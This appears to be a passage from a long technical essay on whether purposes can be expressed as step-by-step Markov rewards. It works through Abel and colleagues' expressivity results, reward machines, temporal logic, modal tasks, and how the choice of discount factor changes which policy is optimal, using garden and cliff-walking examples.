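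A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* argues that the intentional stance is insufficient for thinking about AI risk. Arguments about that risk cite a system's goals to explain why it would behave in new ways once people put it to use. If having a goal only means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour well, then citing the goal doesn't explain the behaviour. Davidson similarly asked for an account of the "because".

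### An optimal policy in a lookup table

Suppose an engineer works out the optimal policy for watering a garden and stores it as a table with one row for each state. A controller reads the state from its sensors, finds the matching row and opens or closes a valve. It behaves exactly as a perfect planner would, but it never predicts what the water will do or compares one action with another.

This makes no difference to MEG, because the score depends only on the policy and the environment. The controller gets the same score as a person who plans each watering. Orseau and colleagues' test also depends on behaviour, but it takes into account how simple the rival descriptions are. A table with two rows is at least as simple as a goal, so the controller would probably count as a device, or as a borderline case like the thermostat. A table for the game of Go would be enormously long, while "it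 wants to win" would still be short. Orseau and colleagues make this point about the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without looking ahead. That part is entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. By this standard, a longer table is more likely to count as an agent, provided that a short goal accounts for all its rows.

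The causal view gives the opposite answer for tables of any length. The controller opens the valve because the row contains "open", and nothing in the controller represents moist soil as something to bring about. The engineer did have that purpose, and it explains why the row contains "open", so the engineer's purpose is a cause of the watering.

The behavioural test gives the same result in simple cases. If someone lays a hose that is certain to keep the bed moist, the controller still opens its valve, so it did not intend to make the bed moist. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar criterion from Kenton and colleagues, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A fixed table does not adapt, but the engineer and the table together might if she calculates a new table whenever the soil changes.

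An observer can also use MEG to detect the difference by changing the environment and calculating the score again. Suppose the controller always opens the valve, and someone moves it to a plot where the soil stays moist only if nobody waters it. A planner who knows about the new soil will wait and score 0.69 for each decision. The controller will keep watering, which is now the worst possible policy, so it scores −0.69, or 0.69 if the minus sign is omitted. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing agents under such changes might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

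No behavioural test can detect that a controller is a lookup table if the table has a row for every change an observer might make, including the hose and the new soil. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may attribute intentions to anything that adapts. On Dennett's view, the lookup-table controller has the purpose in the full sense, because treating it as wanting moist soil predicts what it does in every situation. A defender of the causal view would have to examine the controller's internal workings to decide whether it has the purpose.

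## Whether satisfaction can be scored one step at a time

The step-scoring assumption is that a number for each action in each state can capture how well a purpose is satisfied. Abel and colleagues tested this with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice knows what she wants Bob to do but can communicate it only through a Markov reward, whose discounted sum Bob maximises.

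Whether Alice can always succeed depends on the kind of task she has in mind, and Abel and colleagues consider three. A *set of acceptable policies* divides all policies into good and bad. A *ranking of policies* has more levels, such as great, good and dangerous. A *ranking of trajectories* orders histories of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer one within twenty.

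A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses a ranking of policies if their values come out in the order Alice wants, and a ranking of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express, and one small example is enough to show this for all three.

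### Two beds and two crops

Suppose a gardener works on her front bed one day and her back bed the next. On each visit she sows a row of beans or a row of peas. She wants only beans in one bed and only peas in the other, and doesn't mind which bed gets which crop. The state is the bed she is standing at, so a policy assigns one crop to each bed, and two of the four policies are acceptable.

She goes to the other bed next whatever she sows, so her choices do not affect how often she visits each bed. If she starts at the front and γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits to the front bed is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. For the back bed it is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74. With the front crop written first, the acceptable policies have these values:

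V(beans, peas) = 5.26 × r(front, beans) + 4.74 × r(back, peas)

V(peas, beans) = 5.26 × r(front, peas) + 4.74 × r(back, beans)

Together, the two lines contain each of the four rewards once, with its weight. So do the values of the two unacceptable policies. Therefore:

V(beans, peas) + V(peas, beans) = V(beans, beans) + V(peas, peas)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of rewards. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both unacceptable ones optimal.

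The same argument applies to the other two kinds of task, because a set of acceptable policies is a ranking with two levels, and the returns of the possible two-day trajectories satisfy the same equation with weights of 1 and 0.9.

Abel and colleagues also say that the task is inexpressible for every discount factor and all transition probabilities, so the alternating visits only simplify the arithmetic. A general proof can be built from their work on algorithms. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy at least as good from every state. Changing one crop in an acceptable policy always gives an unacceptable one. So if both acceptable policies are better than both unacceptable ones, both must be optimal. But then beans and peas are both optimal at each bed, which makes the unacceptable policies optimal too.

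The right crop for the back bed depends on what is growing in the front bed, which the state does not record.

Abel and Ho later summarised the theorem as though every finite environment contained an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a policy is a single action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always expresses the acceptable set.

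Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Suppose the gardener only wants beans in at least one bed. By the equation above, if the three acceptable policies have equal values, sowing peas in both beds has the same value. A reward of 1 for sowing beans and 0 for sowing peas meets the looser standard. Beans in both beds then has a value of 10, beans only at the front 5.26, beans only at the back 4.74, and peas in both 0. But this reward favours beans in both beds, a preference she does not have. Even on the looser standard, no such reward captures her original purpose, because the proof does not assume that the two acceptable policies have equal values.

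### Moving in one direction

Abel and colleagues' second example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The state is the robot's square, and the acceptable policies are to always go north, always go east, always go south or always go west.

Skalse and Abate give a rule that explains why no reward works. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal policies for some reward only if it contains every policy that always chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions for each state, and no others. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then both moves are on the list for every square, so a staircase of alternating moves is also optimal. The rule also excludes the purpose of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes "always rock" optimal.

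If the robot always starts in the centre of the grid, a reward given at each step can pick out the straight courses. The first move and any later move directly away from the centre earn 0, and every other move earns −1. Only straight courses then have a return of 0, because the robot's position shows which way it has been going. This doesn't work if the robot may start anywhere, since a square north of the centre may then be the first square of a journey east.

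In their summary for DeepMind, Abel and colleagues use a version without this loophole. The robot has to go all the way round a central obstacle, in either direction. Both routes pass through the same squares, so the robot's position does not show which way it was going. A reward that makes both routes optimal also makes it optimal to turn back halfway.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Alice can use the same method for every task instead of writing a new proof each time. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and the environment, like 5.26 and 4.74 in the gardener's case. If Alice knows the environment, only the rewards are unknown, so each requirement that one policy be better than another is a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming is a standard method for solving many of these inequalities at once.

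Abel and colleagues have the program look for rewards that maximise ε, the margin by which the acceptable policies beat the others. If the largest possible ε is above 0, the program has found a reward for the task. Otherwise there is none. For the two beds, the inequalities include:

V(beans, peas) ≥ V(beans, beans) + ε

V(peas, beans) ≥ V(peas, peas) + ε

Adding them and cancelling the equal sums leaves 0 ≥ 2ε, so the program reports failure.

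To ensure that the acceptable policies beat all the others, the program only has to make them beat the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, but if two are acceptable, at most 16 others differ from one of them in a single state. Any other policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. That series must include one of the 16, so the original policy cannot be better than that one.

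The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task. However, the task includes a list of acceptable policies that somebody has to write out, and this list may be enormous. The method also requires rewards that can take any value. If Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for a ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

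Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how many tasks are expressible. For each point on their graphs, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested each one. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, randomly chosen transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

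In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. More tasks were expressible under the looser standard. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, though they warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

A random set of policies is a poor model of a purpose, however. By Skalse and Abate's rule, two policies can be the only optimal ones if and only if they differ in exactly one state. Each of the 81 policies differs in this way from only 8 of the other 80, so most random pairs fail. The policies acceptable for a real purpose usually have something in common, and the experiment does not measure how often such purposes fail.

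A second experiment compared a reward designed by the program with a conventional one. A simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a flag without falling into a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious, the agent moved at right angles to the route when it was next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. With the designed reward, the agent soon learned one of these policies. With +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues do not consider either result better, since the two rewards express different aims.

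### Goals defined by policies

Some of these failures arise because Alice defines her task as a set of policies. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, there are two states, and the agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right state. Alice accepts only the policy that chooses the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. No reward function can give this policy a higher score than the one that chooses the second action in both states, because the agent behaves identically under both policies.

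This failure is not a problem for Bowling and colleagues, because the two policies are equally good under their definition of a goal. They treat such cases, like the copied policy that leaves the agent nothing to work out, as reasons against defining goals by behaviour.

A gardener with two beds prefers peas at the back after sowing beans at the front, and beans at the back after sowing peas at the front. These are preferences between histories, so they count as a goal under Bowling and colleagues' definition. They violate γ-indifference, under which an earlier step can shrink the gap between two continuations but never reverse it. The example is therefore still a counterexample to step-by-step scoring under that definition.

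Their objection is more damaging to another result in Abel and colleagues' paper, which concerns a single task in several environments. If Alice lists the environments, the linear program can combine the inequalities from all of them and search for one reward that works in every environment. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task is expressible in each environment separately.

The proof uses two environments with the same states and actions, which can be pictured as two gardens. In each, a cart with two levers starts at random in the sun or the shade. In the first garden, the left lever keeps the cart where it is and the right lever moves it to the other place. In the second, the levers are swapped. The task is to pull the left lever in the sun and the right lever in the shade. In the first garden, doing this takes the cart to the sun and keeps it there, so a reward for being in the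 sun expresses the task. In the second, it takes the cart to the shade and keeps it there, so a reward for being in the shade expresses the task. No single reward based only on where the cart is works in both gardens.

Abel and colleagues prove this only for rewards that depend on the state alone, although they suspect similar cases exist for other rewards. If the reward may also depend on the action, scoring 1 for the left lever in the sun and for the right lever in the shade solves their example. This reward merely copies the policy, but the task itself was to pull certain levers, regardless of what the levers did. Someone who wanted the cart in the sun would accept different policies in the two gardens, and a single reward for sun would express that purpose in both.

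### Putting memory into the state

The obvious reply to the two beds and the grid is that the states leave something out. The robot's square is enough to predict where its next move will take it, but whether that move serves the purpose also depends on the move before it.

The grid task can be expressed with a Markov reward if the state also records the robot's last direction, or "none" before the first move. The reward is 0 for the first move and for continuing in the recorded direction, and −1 for any turn. From any starting square, only the straight courses then have a return of 0. With the extra variable, a grid of 100 squares has 500 states.

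For the gardener, the variable can record which crop she sowed last, with a reward of 1 whenever she sows the other one. Bowling and colleagues credit this kind of repair to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which resolves the two-state example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

Many ordinary purposes need such a repair. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two examples, bringing coffee only to someone who has asked for it and not yet had it, and serving food only while one's hands are still clean from washing. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that such tasks may be the norm in practice. This is plausible because a description of the physical situation rarely includes what people have asked for or promised.

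A *reward machine* is a systematic way to add the memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it in *Reward Machines* as a device with a finite number of internal states. Certain events in the environment move it from one state to another, and its current state determines which rewards the agent can receive.

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the robot collects coffee, the reward machine moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task. Breaking a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on the past, but if the agent knows both its own location and the reward machine's state, the reward depends only on the current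 step. They show that each policy for these combined states has the same expected return in an ordinary MDP as it does with the reward machine.

A reward machine can also help the gardener who never wants the bed to stay dry for three days in a row. Her reward depended on the history, but she doesn't have to remember the whole season. This machine is enough:

| Machine's state before today | If the bed is moist today | If the bed is dry today |
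|---|---|---|
| No dry days running | Stay, reward 0 | Move to "one", reward 0 |
| One dry day running | Move to "none", reward 0 | Move to "two", reward 0 |
| Two dry days running | Move to "none", reward 0 | Move to "failed", reward −1 |
| Failed | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

Purposes like hers can also be written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Her purpose becomes "always not (dry, and dry next, and dry after that)". Another formula is "always, if someone asks for coffee, eventually deliver it". Each formula is true or false of a whole course of events, so writing one doesn't require choosing a score for each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that programs can translate such specifications into reward machines. Whether the discounted rewards then favour the courses of events that make the formula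 true is a separate question.

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, can express conditions such as keeping moisture above a threshold for two hours. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines it with reward machines, so an event can depend on a sequence of experiences as well as the present state.

### What the larger state costs

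A finite machine can remember only a fixed amount of information, so it might count doses of fertiliser as "none", "one" and "more". That is enough for the purpose of fertilising exactly once. But it cannot check whether the gardener has watered the left bed exactly as often as the right, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machines can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the machine's rules with a richer language that can keep such counts.

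More memory means more states. A purpose that depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the past may require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states for every state of the environment, so a grid of 100 squares could become more than 100,000 combined states. Remembering the full history can require even more, since an environment with only two states and two actions has four possibilities at each step and more than a million histories after ten steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards.

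An agent can use the reward machine's structure to learn more from each experience. When a robot without coffee walks down a corridor, it can also work out what the same walk would have earned with coffee, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that such methods needed less experience and led to better policies.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office task in which a robot earns 1, 2 and 10 for completing three stages in the right order. The reward machine also needs an explicit labelling function to detect when each stage is complete. Detecting that "the robot is at the coffee machine" is easy, but detecting that "the customer has withdrawn her request" is much harder.

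The step-scoring assumption is a meaningful restriction only because of these drawbacks, since it excludes almost nothing if the state may include the whole history. Purposes differ in how much of the past the state has to record. The grid task requires one direction, and the three dry days require a number from 0 to 3. The modeller has to understand the purpose before choosing what to record, so an observer who starts with only the robot's square may try every possible reward and never find the right one.

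### Purposes about what could happen

Some purposes depend on what could happen as well as on what does happen. Skalse and Abate give the example of always being *able* to return to the starting state, which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. They call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Such purposes can make behaviour safer. An agent trained in a simulation to avoid unsafe states may pass very close to them, because this appears harmless in the simulation. An agent that also avoids states from which it *could* quickly reach danger has some protection if the simulation was wrong. Skalse and Abate also connect modal tasks to research on preventing side effects.

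They represent a modal task by a reward r(s, a, τ), which depends on the transition probabilities τ as well as on the state and action. They prove that, in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as r. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference.

The proof is very short. For a single environment, substituting its transition probabilities into the formula leaves a reward that depends only on state and action. The second part follows directly from how Skalse and Abate define a dependence that makes no difference. The theorem itself therefore establishes little, and the important question is whether actual purposes depend on τ in this way.

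Some purposes clearly depend on more than the sequence of states and actions. Suppose a gardener goes out through her gate, spends the day in the lane, and wants always to be able to go back. The gate might open from both sides, or it might lock behind her. If she never tries to return, the states and actions are the same either way, but she can go back only if the gate opens from both sides.

Extra memory therefore doesn't help. Even a reward that depends on the complete history must give both days the same score, because the difference lies in something that did not happen. Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what occurs. Computation tree logic can describe the branching courses that events might take.

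The gardener needs to know whether the gate locks. If she knows that it does, she can penalise going into the lane. She could also include "the gate locks" in the state, treating the two gardens as parts of one larger environment. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward means listing every state from which return is possible, which is laborious and requires the detailed knowledge that a learning agent is supposed to do without. This objection is serious for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but less so for someone like the hospital's auditor, who has to write down the transition probabilities anyway and could have a computer make the list.

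One could also reply that people want to be able to go back only because they may need to. If the gardener expects some chance of rain, an ordinary reward for getting home when it rains already gives her a reason to avoid a gate that locks. This accounts for many purposes about what remains possible, but not for someone who is certain she will stay in the lane all day and still objects to being locked out.

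Skalse and Abate sketch a method for agents that don't know their environment, but they did not implement it. While pursuing its main task, the agent also learns the optimal value of a second task, such as returning to the start. It doesn't have to carry out the second task, only to estimate how well it could. The reward for the main task then depends on this estimate. To preserve the ability to return, Skalse and Abate suggest multiplying each reward by a number that falls to 0 when return is impossible.

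That formula works only if the original rewards are never negative. Suppose the main task gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches a destination. If the agent falls into a pit from which it can't return, each later negative reward is multiplied by 0, so the agent has an incentive to fall in.

Their formula for avoiding danger subtracts the estimate instead. The second task here is to enter an unsafe state, with a reward of 1 for doing so and a discount factor of 0.7. If entering it ends the second task, the formula subtracts 1 when the agent is one step from the unsafe state, 0.7 when it is two steps away, and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, when it is five steps away. The agent receives this penalty even if it never enters the unsafe state.

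## Whether a discounted sum measures satisfaction over time

Suppose the gardener has scored every step correctly. The meaning of the discount factor γ still partly determines whether the discounted sum of those scores ranks whole summers according to her purpose.

### Three reasons for discounting

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, offer three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. All three give the same formula, but only the interest rate describes something a person wants.

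An interest rate expresses a preference for having things sooner, and that preference can be part of a purpose. A physician treating an infection wants the patient well this week rather than next, because an extra week of illness is a worse result. A physician who wants to get home for supper also prefers an early diagnosis, but that preference is not part of the purpose of treatment. An auditor choosing γ for that purpose should count only the harm that delay does to the patient.

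The chance that the process will end is a fact about the environment. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that if an agent's lifetime has the same chance of ending at every step, the discounted sum equals the expected *undiscounted* sum over that lifetime. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an average of 19 further periods. The gardener could therefore stop discounting and add a state called "garden lost", which she enters with probability 1 − γ at each step and never leaves. Moving to a safer garden would not change her purpose, though it might change her plans.

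On this interpretation, an engineer can calculate γ instead of choosing it. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, for which γ is about 0.999998.

The same paper calls the need for a finite sum an unsatisfactory reason for discounting, because it doesn't explain what γ means. Any γ below 1 would make the sum finite. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while researchers in reinforcement learning often treat it as a setting to tune, partly because discounting helps their calculations converge. A γ tuned to help calculations converge does not describe anyone's purpose.

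The discount factor γ can also combine several reasons for discounting. If the gardener values a moist day tomorrow at 0.98 of a moist day today, and has a 1% chance of losing the garden overnight, then γ is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97, though only the factor of 0.98 is part of her purpose.

### How the discount factor changes what is best

In the garden example, "always water" is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1, because waiting never gains anything. The discount factor matters when an early reward competes with a later one. Suppose the owner of an old pear tree can fell it for timber worth 5 or keep it and pick fruit worth 1 every year for ever, starting this year. The fruit is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is more than 5 only if γ is above 0.8. With the same scores for timber and fruit, she should fell the tree if γ is 0.75, which makes the fruit worth 4, and keep it if γ is 0.9, which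 makes the fruit worth 10.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which three ways of adding up the same rewards favour three different actions. One action leads to 2 per step from the third step onwards, another to 10 per step from the sixth, and another to 11 per step from the seventh:

| Later reward per step | Total over 5 steps | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
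| 2 | 6 | 16.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 59.0 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 58.5 | 11 |

If γ is raised above about 0.91, the discounted sum also ranks the last action highest, and if γ is lowered to 0.2, it ranks highest the action that gives a reward of 2. Choosing a reward for each step therefore doesn't fully specify what someone wants, because the ranking of the actions also depends on γ.

### What the X-ray verdict rests on

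In the X-ray model, sending the clear X-rays as well as the unclear ones lowers the value of the physician's policy by 10.8 × γ(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

The finding that the needless referral was not for treatment therefore depends on the discount. Tschantz and colleagues need the non-redundancy rule only for records sent after the diagnosis.

If an auditor removed the discount by setting γ to 1, checking actions one at a time would not rule out the needless referral, because sending a clear X-ray would then be worth 12, and the check rejects only actions worth 0 or less. The broader rule in the 2011 report discards an optimal policy if deleting steps from anywhere in its course of action can leave the course of another optimal policy. This version would rule out the needless referral, because deleting it leaves the sensible physician's course. However, Tschantz and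 colleagues define their model only for γ strictly between 0 and 1, and their auditing algorithm divides by 1 − γ, so the account as published requires the discount.

The auditor's reason for discounting therefore matters. The auditor doesn't need to discount to keep the sum finite, since each patient gets at most one diagnosis. The verdict reflects something real about treatment if delay harms the patient or the patient might leave before getting a diagnosis, but not if the auditor picked γ = 0.99 out of habit.

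A small change in score can also reverse the verdict when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.999, a second opinion that raised the score of a diagnosis from 12 to 12.02 would make the referral optimal. An auditor who objects to needless referrals because they expose private records could give each one a score of −0.1, penalising them even at γ = 1. But the reward function would then represent privacy as well as treatment.

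### Preferences that no fixed discount fits

So far the difficulty has been to choose the right γ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that there may not be one. He imagines an agent walking for ever along the side of a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. The walker can step down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

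| Course | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| Start on the middle path and step down at once | 80 |
| Stay on the middle path for one step, then step down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and go straight down to the low one | 70 |
| Stay on the high path for one step, then go straight down | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |

None of these preferences looks irrational. The walker likes the low path best and wants to reach it soon, but would rather stay on the high path forever than stay on the middle one.

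If γ is fixed, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ, because staying there for one step and then going down is worth 60, and going down at once is worth 70. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying in the middle for ever must be worth more than staying high for ever, although the walker prefers staying high. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are −3 for high and −2 for middle, so staying on each path for ever is worth −30 and −20 respectively.

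The conflict disappears if the discount can depend on the state and the action. If a step on the high path earns 25 and multiplies everything later by 0.5, staying high for ever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking one step before descending is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. If a step on the middle path earns 0 and multiplies everything later by 0.875, staying there for ever is worth 0, and taking one step before descending is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. These values match the table.

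Pitis's case for such discounts rests on seven axioms. Four are a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Another says that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same behaviour from a given state. *Dynamic consistency* says that an agent ranks plans for what to do next in the same way before and after taking an action. *Horizon continuity* says that changes to a plan make less and less difference to its utility as they move further into the future. From these he derives:

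U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the plan for later steps, s′ is the next state and Γ(s, a) is the discount for taking action a in state s. The axioms do not require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

The discount factor Γ can even be greater than 1, which the Markov Reward Theorem rules out. Suppose the walker tries to stay on the high path, but half the time slips to the middle and then goes down to the low path. If Γ is 1.2 for each attempt, the utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the walker never stays on the high path for ever. Pitis traces the usual limit of 1 to the requirement that every conceivable sequence have a utility, including impossible ones such as a chess player making the same opening move again and again. In economics, Stachurski and Zhang similarly require only that the discount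 factor be below 1 on average in the long run, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports.

This weakens the planning account of purpose less than it might seem to, because Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives it the right value. An auditor who asks only whether an action belongs to an optimal plan could use that reward. But writing it requires knowing the optimal utilities first, much as writing a reward that copies a policy requires knowing the policy. The reward may also rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, and Pitis points out that an agent may never find the optimal policy.

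Variable discounts are hard to specify in practice, as Pitis acknowledges. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards more than 10% more valuable. Few people could say which of those two values fits their preferences, let alone choose one for every action in every state.

### Averages for purposes without an end

For a purpose that is never finished, such as keeping a garden bed moist, we can drop γ and use the average reward per step instead. "Always water" averages 1, "water only when dry" averages two thirds, and "never water" averages 0. This ranking seems right, and it doesn't require choosing a discount factor.

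A year of early neglect does not change the long-run average, but Kaelbling and colleagues describe a fix called *bias optimality*, which breaks ties between policies with the same average by comparing the extra reward each gains early on.

Average reward works much less well for purposes that can be completed. A diagnosis scores 12 once, which averages to 0 over endless steps, so a physician who gives up scores the same as one who succeeds. Breaking ties by early reward puts the sensible physician, with 11.76, ahead of the one who never sends a record, with 10.8. But the physician who always sends one also gets 11.76, because delay doesn't lower his score without a discount or a penalty for each step.

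### Goals to be met eventually or always

Sometimes delay shouldn't count, as when a gardener wants a cutting to take root eventually and doesn't care when. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that the usual discounted reward gives a score of γᵏ for first reaching a target at step k. The expected score therefore depends on speed as well as the probability of success.

Suppose one method is certain to root the cutting after 20 steps, and another has an even chance of rooting it at once and otherwise kills it. At γ = 0.9, the slow method scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the risky one scores 0.5. The slow method scores higher only if γ is above about 0.966. If it took 200 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.997. Someone who knows the garden can choose γ accordingly, but for any fixed γ below 1, a certain method will score lower than the risky one if it is slow enough.

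"Always" goals have the reverse problem. Suppose the gardener never wants the bed to flood, and the first flood gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.9, a flood that is certain to happen in 50 steps has a value of about −0.005, while a 1% chance of a flood now has a value of −0.01. An agent that maximises the discounted sum would therefore choose the certain flood.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that when an agent has to learn the transition probabilities, no conversion of "eventually" or "always" goals into discounted rewards can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the goal. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) reports that some conversions preserve the optimal policies, but their parameters depend on those unknown probabilities.

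If a task has a known time limit, γ can be set high enough to keep the discounted score close to the true probability of success. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers tasks that end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, with a limit of H steps. The discounted score is within ξ of the probability of success if γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H). For an error of at most 0.01 over 100 steps, a γ of 0.9999 is enough. If every attempt lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes only at the end, any positive γ ranks strategies correctly, because discounting multiplies all their scores by the same number.

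Raising γ can also make the agent choose the wrong action. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for one step on the way to the goal. The other avoids bad states unless the agent slips, in which case it is stuck in one for ever. The second action is better, since the first never succeeds. Let γ be 0.8, the reward for the goal 1, and the penalty for each step in a bad state r. The discounted penalty for being stuck for ever is r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, compared with r for passing through. With a 10% chance of slipping, the second action's expected penalty is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose correctly. With a 30% chance it is 1.5r, so increasing r only makes the right action look worse. At γ = 0.99 the penalty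 for being stuck is 100r, and even a 1% chance of slipping makes the agent choose the wrong action, whatever the value of r.

Part of the problem here comes from scoring each step separately. If the state recorded whether the agent had already entered a bad state, a designer could penalise only the first entry. Average rewards need memory too. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car may drive on forever just as a car that never visited would, so an average of memoryless rewards cannot distinguish the two cars. A reward machine that counts the visits solves this. The paper proves that average rewards with finite memory of this kind can represent every goal in linear temporal logic, which discounted rewards cannot do.

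Discounting such goals can still be useful, because an agent may be unable to learn the exact ones. Suppose one kind of soil always stays moist and another dries out with a probability of 0.0001 at each step. The chance of staying moist for ever is 1 for the first soil and 0 for the second, yet no fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart reliably. Littman and colleagues therefore give words such as "always" a constant chance of expiring at each step. If that chance is 0.1, the second soil stays moist until the word expires with a probability of about 0.999, so confusing the two soils hardly matters. The drawback is that the goal changes from keeping the bed moist for ever to keeping it moist until a random deadline.

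### Plans that survive the passage of time

A constant γ has one advantage that other ways of discounting by delay lack. Suppose the gardener can pick 10 kilos of peas on day 10 or wait until day 12 and pick 14. With γ = 0.9 she multiplies each crop by 0.9 for every day of delay. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists and economists use to describe people's impatience for things close at hand, she divides it by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days. With k = 0.5, the value used in an example in *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), the crops compare as follows:

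| Discounting | Judged on | Pick on day 10 | Pick on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Day 0 | 3.49 | 3.95 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Day 10 | 10 | 11.34 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | Day 0 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | Day 10 | 10 | 7 |

With exponential discounting, the two extra days multiply the later crop's value by 0.81 whenever she makes the comparison. With hyperbolic discounting, they multiply it by 6/7 on day 0 but by only 1/2 on day 10. She plans to wait at first, is indifferent on day 7, and then prefers the earlier crop, although she has learned nothing new about the peas. The economist Robert Strotz identified this kind of inconsistency in 1955.

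Tjalling Koopmans, another economist, supplied the axioms in 1960. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* summarises them, *stationarity* requires preferences to depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and *impatience* requires preferring earlier rewards to otherwise equal later ones. Together they imply a single discount factor between 0 and 1. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) adds that someone who violates stationarity only slightly must have a nearly exponential discount curve.

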